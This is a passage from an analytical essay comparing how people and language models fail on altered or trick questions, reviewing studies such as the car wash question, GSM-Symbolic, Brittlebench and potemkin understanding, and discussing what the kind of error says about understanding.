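Some experts cope with change better than others. In 1986 Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate at the tasks they have practised, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their procedures work and can modify them or invent new ones. An adaptive cook, for example, knows what the eggs do in a recipe and can find a substitute when there are none. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people become adaptive experts when their conditions vary, when they can experiment without serious consequences for mistakes, and when those around them value understanding.

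A third chess experiment by Bilalić and colleagues shows what the difference might look like. The participants were 12 specialists in one line of play, five of them grandmasters. In the first position, a standard plan was correct. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan no longer worked, as every specialist knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had moved and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found the solution, and none of the other seven players did. Most of the players mentioned the plan and rejected it. The successful grandmasters also disliked their other options, so they went back and examined the plan more closely.

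The grandmasters behaved like adaptive experts, and the others like routine experts who apply the rule that a bishop on that square rules out the plan. But the experiment does not show that these are two kinds of expertise. The successful players had much higher ratings, and Bilalić and colleagues attribute their flexibility largely to greater knowledge, which helped them judge the position. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare equally rated players, some of whom had practised with varied positions and others with repetitive ones.

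In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had spent much of his studying the successes of people such as fire commanders. Helm, McCormick and Reyna, discussing the two approaches, explain that intuition in this sense is the recognition of patterns stored in memory. Kahneman and Klein agreed that the environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and that the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with feedback. Larrick and Feiler connect these conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explaining that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable. Someone who picks shares for decades may therefore gain confidence without gaining skill.

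Both conditions concern the situations in which the expert learned, so a trustworthy intuition can become unreliable when the situation changes. An aircraft in cloud behaves predictably, but the 20 pilots had learned its behaviour only with a horizon in view. The accountants' habits were correct until the law changed. The chess players had a predictable game and years of practice, but because smothered mate did win, they got no feedback showing that a shorter win existed.

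### What expert failure shows

Skilled people can fail because of what they know. The chess experiments are the clearest evidence, since the researchers could show both that the players had the ability and what kept them from using it. In the first experiment, 23 of 34 experts missed a three-move win, and all 23 found it after the researchers moved one bishop. Suppose that players who lack the ability always miss such a win, and that a player is equally likely to have or lack it before the test. A miss then raises the probability that the player lacks the ability to only about 60% (odds of 100 to 68), because about 68% of players who have the ability also miss the win.

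The calculation applies only where a familiar answer competes with a better one. In the first two chess experiments the familiar answer, smothered mate, still won the game, so a critic of language models could fairly object that choosing it was not an error like miscounting or self-contradiction. But in the third experiment most specialists rejected the correct plan, and the accountants applied the tax law incorrectly, so knowledge can lead to wrong answers as well as slow ones.

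The chess players' excuse passes the removal test. Models that answer the altered surgeon riddle as if it were the original may be failing in the same way, but their defenders would have to run the same test on them.

### How quickly people adapt

Experts who fail in new conditions often adapt quickly. Constance Clarke and Merrill Garrett found in 2004 that English speakers were slower to process English spoken with a strong Spanish or Chinese accent, but that much of the delay disappeared within a minute, sometimes after two to four sentences.

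The first flight was only the pre-test of a training course, according to an article on the famous 178 seconds by AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots. In four further lessons, Bryan and colleagues taught the pilots to take their hands off the control wheel, lower the landing gear, reduce power, adjust the aircraft to fly level at low speed and then turn back using only the rudder pedals. Two pilots needed an extra lesson. In the final test, each pilot made three attempts to enter simulated cloud, turn round and descend under control, and 59 of the 60 attempts succeeded. By then the pilots had spent an average of two hours and three minutes flying on instruments.

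This is impressive, but the pilots did not work out the solution themselves. They had an instructor and a card on the panel listing steps designed to avoid the need for most instrument-flying skills. In two hours they learned a way out of one dangerous situation, but Bryan and colleagues say that pilots with this training could not use it to fly through cloud to a chosen place.

Quick learning can also make people rigid in new ways. Luchins needed only five problems to make people overlook an obvious solution. In a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, 10 of 12 chess players missed two shorter wins because they had just practised smothered mate. Half the players then practised one of the shorter wins and half the other. When they returned to the original position, each group found the win it had practised and missed the other.

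Language models can also adjust quickly. In Lampinen's study of nested grammar, Chinchilla got most of the hardest items right after only two example sentences.

Old habits can return even after successful training. Once the pilots had passed the test, the instructor invited them to try any method they thought might work better. Two tried to damp the aircraft's rocking by keeping their hands on the control wheel, but their mistimed corrections made it worse, and both let go almost at once.

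## People and language models given the same altered questions

Trick questions mislead people and altered questions mislead language models, but these separate findings do not show whether the same alteration misleads both. A matched test can settle this by giving people and models the same questions under conditions as similar as possible. It also measures how often people fail the questions that critics count against a model.

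### Everyday questions with one word changed

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 questions about everyday cause and effect. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another version the soup is on the table, so the right answer is "colder". Some questions ask for the cause instead, such as where the soup must have been if it got colder. Others concern position. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali.

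The researchers recruited 162 people online in January 2025 and kept the 142 who passed attention checks and did not rush. Each person answered 55 questions, so about 18 people answered each question. The researchers gave the same questions to 46 language models. People averaged 71%, and guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87%. The best of the other open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, did about as well as people.

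People and language models had trouble with similar changes. People scored 92% when an action changed an object's state, as when Ali pours water into a cup, and 79% when it did not, as when Ali fills the sink and an empty glass on the table stays dry. Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model in the same family, also did worse on the kinds of question that people got wrong more often. Across 22 combinations of topic and question form, the correlation between its preference for the right answer and people's accuracy was 0.89, but it scored only 61% overall. The more accurate DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less, though DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on the questions that people got wrong more often.

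To isolate the effect of subject matter, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 16 versions of each of six scenarios, each with a different noun that should not affect the answer. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1% answered correctly when the noun was stew. Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive to the noun than people were, but its answers correlated only moderately with theirs across items (0.40).

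The second group saw some questions again and tended to repeat its mistakes. The paper gives the group's size as 70 people in its results but 49 in its methods. People who got a question wrong the first time had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong the second time. That figure requires a comparison with questions people first got right, but the paper describes repeating only the ones they got wrong, so its exact size is hard to interpret. Many participants also defended their wrong answers in writing.

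Some of these "errors" are doubtful, however. According to the answer key, a painting on Ali's left that someone moves further left ends up on Ali's right, and the 70% of people who chose "left" were marked wrong. In another item, Ali throws a bowling ball and the keyed answer is that it stays close, but about 90% of people chose "far from". The 71% average therefore probably understates how well people reason, though by how much is unclear without checking all 433 keys, which also determine the models' scores.

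The stew question also has a cooperative reading. People normally expect each sentence in a story to matter, so they may assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. People heat stew on a stove more often than coffee, which would explain why the noun matters so much. The question also doesn't specify that the stew was hot to begin with, and a stew straight from the fridge would get warmer on the table. Researchers could test this explanation by adding that the stew is steaming and that nobody moves it. If most people then chose "colder", their original mistake would have been about what the story meant, not how heat works.

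Even with these doubts, 29% is a far better estimate of how often people fail such questions than a guess of 2%. Suppose that a system without understanding guesses between the two options and so fails half the time, while one that understands stoves and tables fails 29% of the time, as people do. If the system was equally likely beforehand to have or lack understanding, one failure raises the probability that it lacks understanding only to 63% (odds of 50 to 29). DeepSeek-R1 failed about a third as often as people, so its failures on these questions are no reason to think it understands less than they do.

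### What attention heads can show about people

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the cause of the human-like errors in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of a text to another. For each question, they wrote three variants that change the right answer, for example by moving the painting from north to south of Ali, and three that keep it the same, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain.

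They then ran a model on the original question while replacing one head's output with its output on a variant. If the variant that changed "north" to "south" shifted the model's answer more than the one that changed the painting to a mountain, they classed the head as sensitive to abstract structure. If changing the noun had the larger effect, they classed it as sensitive to content.

Both kinds of head existed, but the content-sensitive ones predicted human accuracy better. When the researchers switched off those heads, the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the structure-sensitive heads reduced this resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models they tested this way.

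This is good evidence that content-sensitive processing makes these models resemble people, but it is not conclusive. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than switching off random heads did, so part of the lost resemblance may come from the models working less well overall.

The inference from models to people is weaker still. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday human reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching, in which people respond to the whole situation, including its irrelevant details. But language models learn from what people write, so they could reproduce people's errors without reasoning as people do. The experiments also did not switch off anything in the human participants. Studdiford and Lupyan describe the rival view that people reason from an abstract model of the world but run short of time, memory or attention.

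Studdiford and Lupyan argue against this view because the errors are consistent, and lapses of attention should come and go. But people who have the ability can also make consistent errors, as the chess players did when they overlooked the shorter win. Studdiford and Lupyan also grant that people can step back and see that they were wrong about the painting.

### New labels, typos and believable content

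Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and language models the same altered instructions for several tasks that required sorting texts into categories. Replacing the labels with an alternative set or changing their format shifted the judgments of both groups. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected people's judgments less than the models'.

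A shift in judgments is not necessarily a mistake. A careful reader has reason to sort some texts differently when the choice changes from "angry" or "calm" to "hostile" or "friendly", but not when the same labels appear in reverse order. The result therefore favours people on the changes that should not affect judgments.

Subject matter affects both people and language models in logic as well as in everyday reasoning. A 2024 study by Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared the two groups on three tasks, including syllogisms and Wason's card task. Both were more accurate when the content supported the logical answer, as when a valid conclusion was also believable. The two groups were less alike on the card task, where people did much worse than the large models and made different errors. Content affected the large models, which dated from 2022 and 2023, as it did people,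 but they were no worse at logic overall.

Misleading grammar gives a similar result. In "While Anna dressed the baby spat up on the bed", many readers first think Anna dressed the baby, and some still believe it at the end. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested people and models on these "garden-path" sentences. Both did worse on them than on ordinary sentences, and both did better when the misreading was implausible. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. Reading one word after another can explain people's errors, but the models had access to the whole sentence and the question when they answered.

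### Reflection problems with the trap removed

Other alterations have opposite effects on people and models. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) started from problems modelled on the three in the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, the number of people infected with a virus doubles every day, the whole city is infected after six days, and the question is when half the city was infected. The answer is day five.

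The first alteration changed only the numbers. For example, if infections triple every three days and reach everyone in a city after 36 days, 1/27 of the city was infected on day 27, three triplings earlier. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, averaged 86.8% on the original problems, 53.1% when all three numbers were new, and 20.9% when letters replaced two of the numbers. Accuracy did not fall significantly for people or for o1-preview, which was new at the time, so the fall was a weakness of those five models and not of language models in general.

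Next the researchers kept the wording similar but changed the principle. In one set, infections grew by a fixed number each day instead of doubling. In another, people walked together instead of working together, so a larger group covered no more ground. People found both sets easier than the originals. The five models' average on the infection problems fell to 12.5%, and GPT-4 fell from 94.0% to 33.3% on the walking problems.

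A third set changed an addition problem like the bat and ball into one about two routes that share a stretch, so their lengths do not simply add up. People's accuracy fell by 14 points, and the models' fell from 99.1% to 1.5%. Across all three sets, o1-preview averaged 10.0%, and most of its wrong answers were the right answers to the original problems.

The original wording of a question misleads people, and simplifying the principle behind the question removes this source of error. A language model that has seen the original many times in training is instead misled when the principle changes but the wording stays familiar.

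The human baseline is the weak part of the study. Five researchers from the authors' own laboratory each answered a fifth of the problems, with one person per problem, and had to write out the steps. They surely understood the algebra, but five colleagues are too few to give a reliable error rate.

The people also had not spent years practicing the original problems, as the models in effect had. Practice can mislead people too, as it did in Luchins's water-jar experiment. A closer comparison would have people solve all 50 original infection problems before seeing the altered ones. Some would probably keep using doubling on the altered problems. Few would be likely to fail nearly nine times in ten, especially if they had to write out their reasoning, but nobody has run this experiment on these problems.

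### The car wash

In early 2026 a new question spread online. If you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? You have to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models, ten times each. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, always answered "drive", and 33 never did. Of all 530 answers, 20% were right. The models that said "walk" mostly argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

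Wunderlich, who works for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, expected critics to reply that people would fail too. So Opper had a survey firm, Rapidata, ask 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, which Wunderlich treats as matching the average person, but ten answers are too few to distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 90%.

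The survey comes from a vendor and was not peer-reviewed. People only chose between two buttons, while the models also had to give a reason. Nobody reports how carefully people read. If everyone who paid attention chose "drive" and the rest clicked at random, 57% of the sample would have had to click at random for 71.5% to choose "drive". That seems unlikely, but a smaller share of random clicks could explain a good part of the errors.

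The two percentages also measure different things. GPT-5 changed its answer from one run to the next. The human figure comes from 10,000 people who answered once each, so it could reflect a majority who would always say "drive" and a minority who would always say "walk".

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six conditions, with the car wash 100 metres away. The model never answered the bare question correctly, but it was right 85% of the time when instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy only to 30%. The improvement from making the model state its goal first suggests that it already had the knowledge it needed.

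However, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same method and got mixed results. The model answered correctly in all 100 runs when the instructions stood alone, but in only 0% to 30% of runs when they were part of a longer prompt like those companies use in products.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined how seven models weigh the distance against the need to bring the car. Six preferred "walk" in all six phrasings of the question. The study varied the distance and compared the results with a control question about a trip to a coffee shop, where only distance matters. The preference for walking changed with distance in nearly the same way for both questions. The need for the car should have ruled out walking at any distance, but it only made every model somewhat less inclined to walk, by a roughly constant amount.

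GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred "drive" in every phrasing at 100 metres, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It was right because it gave the car more weight, and a test at 100 metres alone would have made it seem to understand the problem. In Wunderlich's test, at 50 metres, the same model answered "drive" only once in ten runs. That result is consistent with the model weighing distance, although the two tests also differed in format.

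*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls the error salience bias, because the stated distance leads a model to overlook the unstated need to have the car there. Whether people make the same error in the same way is still unknown. Researchers could ask different groups of people about 50 metres, 500 metres and five kilometres. If the share choosing "drive" rose with distance, some people would also be weighing how far it is, while those who saw that distance is irrelevant would choose "drive" at any distance.

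### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

The best-known evidence of this kind against language models comes from GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned school arithmetic word problems into templates so that researchers could change the names and numbers. In one version they added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about how many kiwis someone picked over three days mentions that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

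Part of this case has since weakened. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed the templates with 20 models and found that the changes had a statistically significant effect on only eight. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop in accuracy for several models. Only two of the 20 seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

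If an irrelevant clause is the only change to a problem, larger numbers cannot explain its effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their problems with irrelevant clauses, so Qu and Gomes (2026) made their own for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to propose clauses and chose those that were plausible but did not change the answer. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, solved 95.0% of the problems without the clause and 78.0% with it. The smaller Gemma 2 9B fell from 85.9% to 55.6%.

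The clause lowered accuracy because it seemed relevant. When Qu and Gomes added a neutral clause containing the same number, Llama's accuracy fell only to 89.8%, and a neutral clause without a number barely changed it. They traced the failures to the stage at which the model selects which operations to perform. When they doubled the output of attention heads that counteract the distraction, Llama solved 51% of the problems it had got wrong, compared with 19% when they doubled the output of randomly chosen heads.

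So the model often had what it needed to solve the problem, but the clause interfered. Recognizing which facts matter is arguably part of understanding a word problem, though, and a pupil who subtracts the small kiwis has misunderstood the question even if the subtraction is correct. The same is true of adults, but there seems to be no published test of people on these problems. It is therefore not known how many adults would subtract the kiwis, and there is no human result to compare with the 17-point drop.

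These figures also don't cover the strongest current systems, because Qu and Gomes tested three open models from 2024. Several results above, such as o1-preview's steady accuracy when only the numbers changed, suggest that newer models' accuracy might not fall as far.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning reduces brittleness

If models gave brittle answers because they answered too quickly, models that reason first should be much less brittle. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brittlebench* by altering questions from eight widely used tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming without changing their meaning. The alterations included typing errors, missing minor words, extra spaces and paraphrases.

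On the six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging change to the words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, though GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to a minimum. Open models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the strongest systems were not clearly more robust. These figures overstate the effect of a typical typing error because they come from the worst change in each group.

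When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, it changed 2.4 times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But the loss from three kinds of damaged wording shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points, about 15%. The damaged wording also made the written reasoning worse, which may be why reasoning reduced the loss so little.

Reasoning helped with the car wash question, where the missing step was to state the goal, and with the deeply nested sentences. It did not significantly help with garden-path sentences, and adding irrelevant clauses lowered Llama's score by 17 points even though it reasoned step by step. In those cases the model probably misread the problem at the start and reasoned from that misreading.

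*Brittlebench* has no human baseline. Li and colleagues found that typing errors disturb people less than models, but their task was classifying texts, not answering test questions. Readers can usually tell what a misspelt word should be, so people might well lose less than the 2.4 points that Claude Opus 4.5 lost. A small experiment could test this.

### The results side by side

Two percentages joined by an arrow give accuracy before and after the change.

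| Alteration | Effect on people | Effect on models | Date of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee on the table becomes stew | 79% → under 1% | Gemma 4 12B more sensitive to the noun than people | 2026 |
| New labels or label format | Judgments shift | Judgments shift | 2025 or earlier |
| Typing errors or reversed labels in sorting tasks | Smaller shift | Larger shift | 2025 or earlier |
| Content that conflicts with logic | Less accurate | Less accurate | 2022–2023 |
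| Garden-path grammar | Less accurate | Less accurate; best model averaged 78% | 2024 |
| Infection problems with three new numbers | No significant fall | 86.8% → 53.1%; no significant fall for o1-preview | 2022–2024 |
| Doubling becomes steady growth | Easier | 86.8% → 12.5% | 2022–2024 |
| Working together becomes walking together | Easier | GPT-4: 94.0% → 33.3% | 2023 |
| Separate amounts become overlapping routes | Down 14 points | 99.1% → 1.5% | 2022–2024 |
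| Car wash, with a distance that should not matter | 71.5% right | 20% of answers right; 5 of 53 models always right | Up to early 2026 |
| Irrelevant clause in arithmetic | Not tested | Llama-3.3-70B: 95.0% → 78.0% | 2024 |
| Damaged wording in test questions | Not tested | Claude Opus 4.5: down 2.8 points, or 2.4 with reasoning | 2025 |

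## Whether the kind of error matters more than its frequency

Two students can score 70% on the same game theory exam and leave their teacher with very different opinions. One makes mistakes in the long calculations. The other gets those right but writes that both players can come out ahead in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The teacher will suspect that the second student has memorized methods without understanding them.

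Critics of language models can answer "people fail too" by pointing to the kind of error. A model and a group of people may fail equally often, but if the model fails where no competent person would, their equal scores hide a difference in understanding. Suppose that systems without understanding make careless slips on 30% of questions and absurd errors on 20%, while systems with understanding make slips on 25% and absurd errors on 1%. With even prior odds, a slip raises the probability that a system lacks understanding to only 55% (odds of 30 to 25), while an absurd error raises it to 95% (odds of 20 to 1).

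### Correct definitions, wrong uses

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this reply into a formal argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades that give an illusion of substance. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete a line that should rhyme with "out", it chose "soft". It then said, when asked, that the two words don't rhyme.

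Their argument has five steps.

1. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
2. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person might have. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set a keystone.
3. A machine may misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, so the keystone is a valid test for a machine only if its possible misunderstandings match people's.
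4. Language models answer keystone questions correctly and then misuse the concept.
5. So their misunderstandings do not match people's, and a good score on a test made for people does not show that a model understands.

Suppose that people hold one of three views about haikus: that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, which is the definition Mancoridis and colleagues use, that they have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three short lines make a haiku. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then enough to test a person, because only people with the right view say no. A machine that only checks for a total of 17 syllables would also reject this poem, which has 18. But it would accept a poem with lines of 7, 7 and 3 syllables.

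The paper defines an interpretation as a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and the keystone is S. A system has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f matches f* everywhere in S but differs from f* somewhere outside S.

The third step is stronger than the argument needs. The test would still work if a machine had misunderstandings that no person has, as long as each of them led to a wrong answer on the keystone. The extra strength matters little, because the experiments test directly for models that pass the keystone and then fail.

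The first two steps are more doubtful. Whether a question is a keystone depends on which misunderstandings people actually have, which only testing people can establish. If some people also believe that any 17 syllables make a haiku, the question about the 5-8-5 poem is not a keystone for people either. The framework also leaves no room for slips, because it assumes that anyone whose interpretation is f* answers every question correctly, so one wrong answer shows that a person has misunderstood the concept. This is the strict premise that whatever understands a subject performs robustly in it, and people's errors are evidence against that premise here as well.

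### What the models got wrong

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. A correct definition served as the keystone, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the models' definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by saying whether an example fitted the concept, writing an example that met certain constraints, or editing an example so that it did or did not fit.

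The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classification the paper gives a rate of 0.55, but it doubles the share of wrong answers so that guessing scores 1. The models were therefore wrong about 28% of the time. (The version of the paper that Mancoridis and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives 0.44, but the seven models' individual rates average 0.55.)

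Some failures may come from the tasks rather than from a poor grasp of the concepts. Two models failed every writing task in game theory. One task was to produce a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), often without repeating any number. A student who understands Pareto optimality could easily need several attempts. The classification items on psychological biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer was the majority view of three experts on whether the writer showed a given bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the experts on 31% of these items but made no mistakes when writing or editing examples of the same biases. A useful comparison would be how often one expert disagreed with the other two.

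A second experiment tested whether the models had a wrong but stable idea of a concept or no stable idea at all. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged its own examples in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at using the concepts, misclassifying 24% of examples and failing 52% of the editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence. That fits GPT-4o well, but DeepSeek-R1's errors look more like a consistent misreading of the concepts or the instructions.

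Their last experiment used no human markers. After a model answered a question from a standard test correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and marked its own answers. The mark differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time. In one example, the model correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong. Many people who can explain what a second cousin is would also miscount the generations here, though the researchers did not measure how many.

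### Whether people misuse what they can define

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mainly objects to the lack of a human baseline. Its author points out that students memorize definitions to pass exams and cannot always apply them, and also dislikes the doubled scores. The post halves all three rates to undo the doubling, but only the classification rate had been doubled, so the writing and editing failures look half as common as they were. Even so, the author guesses that people who know a definition would not fail 20% to 30% of the time.

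Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that people might fail these tasks too. They answered it with examples of errors that, in their judgement, people who understand the concept would not make. Because they chose the examples for that purpose, the examples show that some of the models' errors look inhuman, but not how many do.

A stricter keystone required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions. This is a good answer to the worry that a definition alone proves little. People who pass more questions would presumably also do better on the rest, but how much better is unknown.

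There is limited evidence that people define a concept and then misapply it. Some people who can state the rule for even numbers call 798 odd, and Studdiford and Lupyan add that many who answer correctly still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. Perhaps the two odd digits mislead them. If so, the error has a structure, as the first step of the argument predicts. But it comes after a correct definition, so stating the rule is not a keystone for people.

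Parity is a single concept, and a few mistaken answers about 798 are not comparable to failures on 28% to 40% of tasks. No published study seems to have tested people on the 32 concepts. Researchers could give the same items to students who had just finished a course in game theory and count errors only among those who gave correct definitions. If the students failed 5% of the time, the models' failures would be good evidence of shallower understanding, but if they failed 25% of the time, the classification result would be much weaker evidence.

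*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) concludes that models notice when a term appears in the wrong context, but often miss incomplete definitions and sometimes reject correct ones because they make false connections.

### Measuring whether errors are alike

Researchers can measure how closely a machine's errors resemble people's. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared image-recognition networks with people by checking whether they got the same images wrong. Two test-takers with similar scores will share some errors by chance, so the method measures the agreement beyond chance.

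If two test-takers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share of the items equal to

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share on which they actually agree in this way, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a κ of 1 means that they get exactly the same items wrong.

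Suppose that a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right. By chance they should share four of their 20 errors and agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. If they share 15 errors, both are wrong on 15 images and both right on 75, so they agree on 90%. Then κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, compared with 0 for chance agreement, though accuracy is 80% in both cases.

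Geirhos and colleagues showed people each image for a fifth of a second and let them choose among 16 categories, such as car and dog. Some images were outlines or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these last images, κ, which measures error overlap beyond chance, averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. If each made 20 errors on 100 images, two people would share about nine errors, a person and ResNet-50 about five, and the two networks about 15.

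The networks made much the same errors as one another and few of the errors people made. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs made more humanlike errors only on silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks very likely use different strategies, and the high agreement among networks makes random mistakes an unlikely explanation. But their claim that zero error consistency (κ) implies different strategies is too strong, because two people who used the same method and erred only through momentary lapses would also have a κ near zero. Two people in this experiment reached a κ of only 0.331, which is the figure to compare a network with.

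All of these networks date from 2020 or earlier. Later work on language models uses other measures but finds a similar pattern. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated experiments in which people had listed properties of abstract concepts, this time with 21 language models. The models listed fewer inner states and more abstract properties than people did. Their answers correlated poorly with people's but well with one another's, and larger models were no closer to people. The task has no wrong answers, though, so these are differences in association rather than errors.

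Similarity to people is also a poor guide to accuracy, since the models that beat people on the everyday cause-and-effect questions resembled them less than weaker models did. A system that made no errors would share none of people's mistakes, and nobody would take that as evidence that it understood less.

### Errors that people do not expect

Strange errors also cause trouble because users don't expect them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge what a model can do after seeing one of its answers. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

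Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, since a correct answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. A small language model trained on the survey could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's estimates. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than a right one (46% against 32%), which helps explain why a single absurd mistake can do so much damage to a model's reputation.

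Vafa and colleagues then used the trained model to estimate people's expectations of eight language models and compared them with the models' actual answers. Llama-2 70B solved an economics problem but failed at simple arithmetic. It tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another worded almost identically. People who saw its correct answer in each pair expected it to get the other question right too.

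A more capable model can do worse in practice if users misjudge what it can do. Imagine that one model can do only arithmetic and everyone knows it. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable calculus, so users trust it with all three. If they ask it equal numbers of each kind of question, it gets 67% right, while the first model gets 100% right because people ask it only arithmetic.

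The measurements support this only weakly. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong. For a user who must be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, but the best was only 0.392. The comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order at that threshold could be due to chance. It also used predictions of what people expect from models from 2024 and earlier, and people have had time since then to learn where models fail.

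An unexpected error may still be a human one, because observers also misjudge other people's failures, even in subjects they know well. Strong chess players badly overestimated how many masters would find the shorter win, and people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong expected nearly everyone else to solve it.

### Strange intelligence and optical illusions

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that critics should expect bizarre errors from a capable machine. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They deny that a single scale could rank all intelligent beings, because there are so many goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them. An intelligence whose structure and history differ from ours will have different strengths and blind spots, so it may show superhuman insight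 and also make mistakes that few people would.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is adversarial images, which are altered so slightly that people see no difference, but which a network then mislabels. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that such networks had built a "Potemkin village" and had not learned the true concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019, that the networks respond consistently to image features people cannot see. They add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

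The comparison is partly apt. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A creature immune to the illusion would find our mistake ridiculous, even though we understand length.

But people can learn that they are seeing an illusion. Someone who has measured the lines still sees one as longer but says they are equal, because people can check what they see against what they know. An image network can't do this, because its label is the only judgement it makes. It is like a person who has to answer at a glance and can't measure the lines. The analogy therefore supports the claim that the network can see well despite the error, but gives weaker support to the claim that the network knows what a strawberry is.

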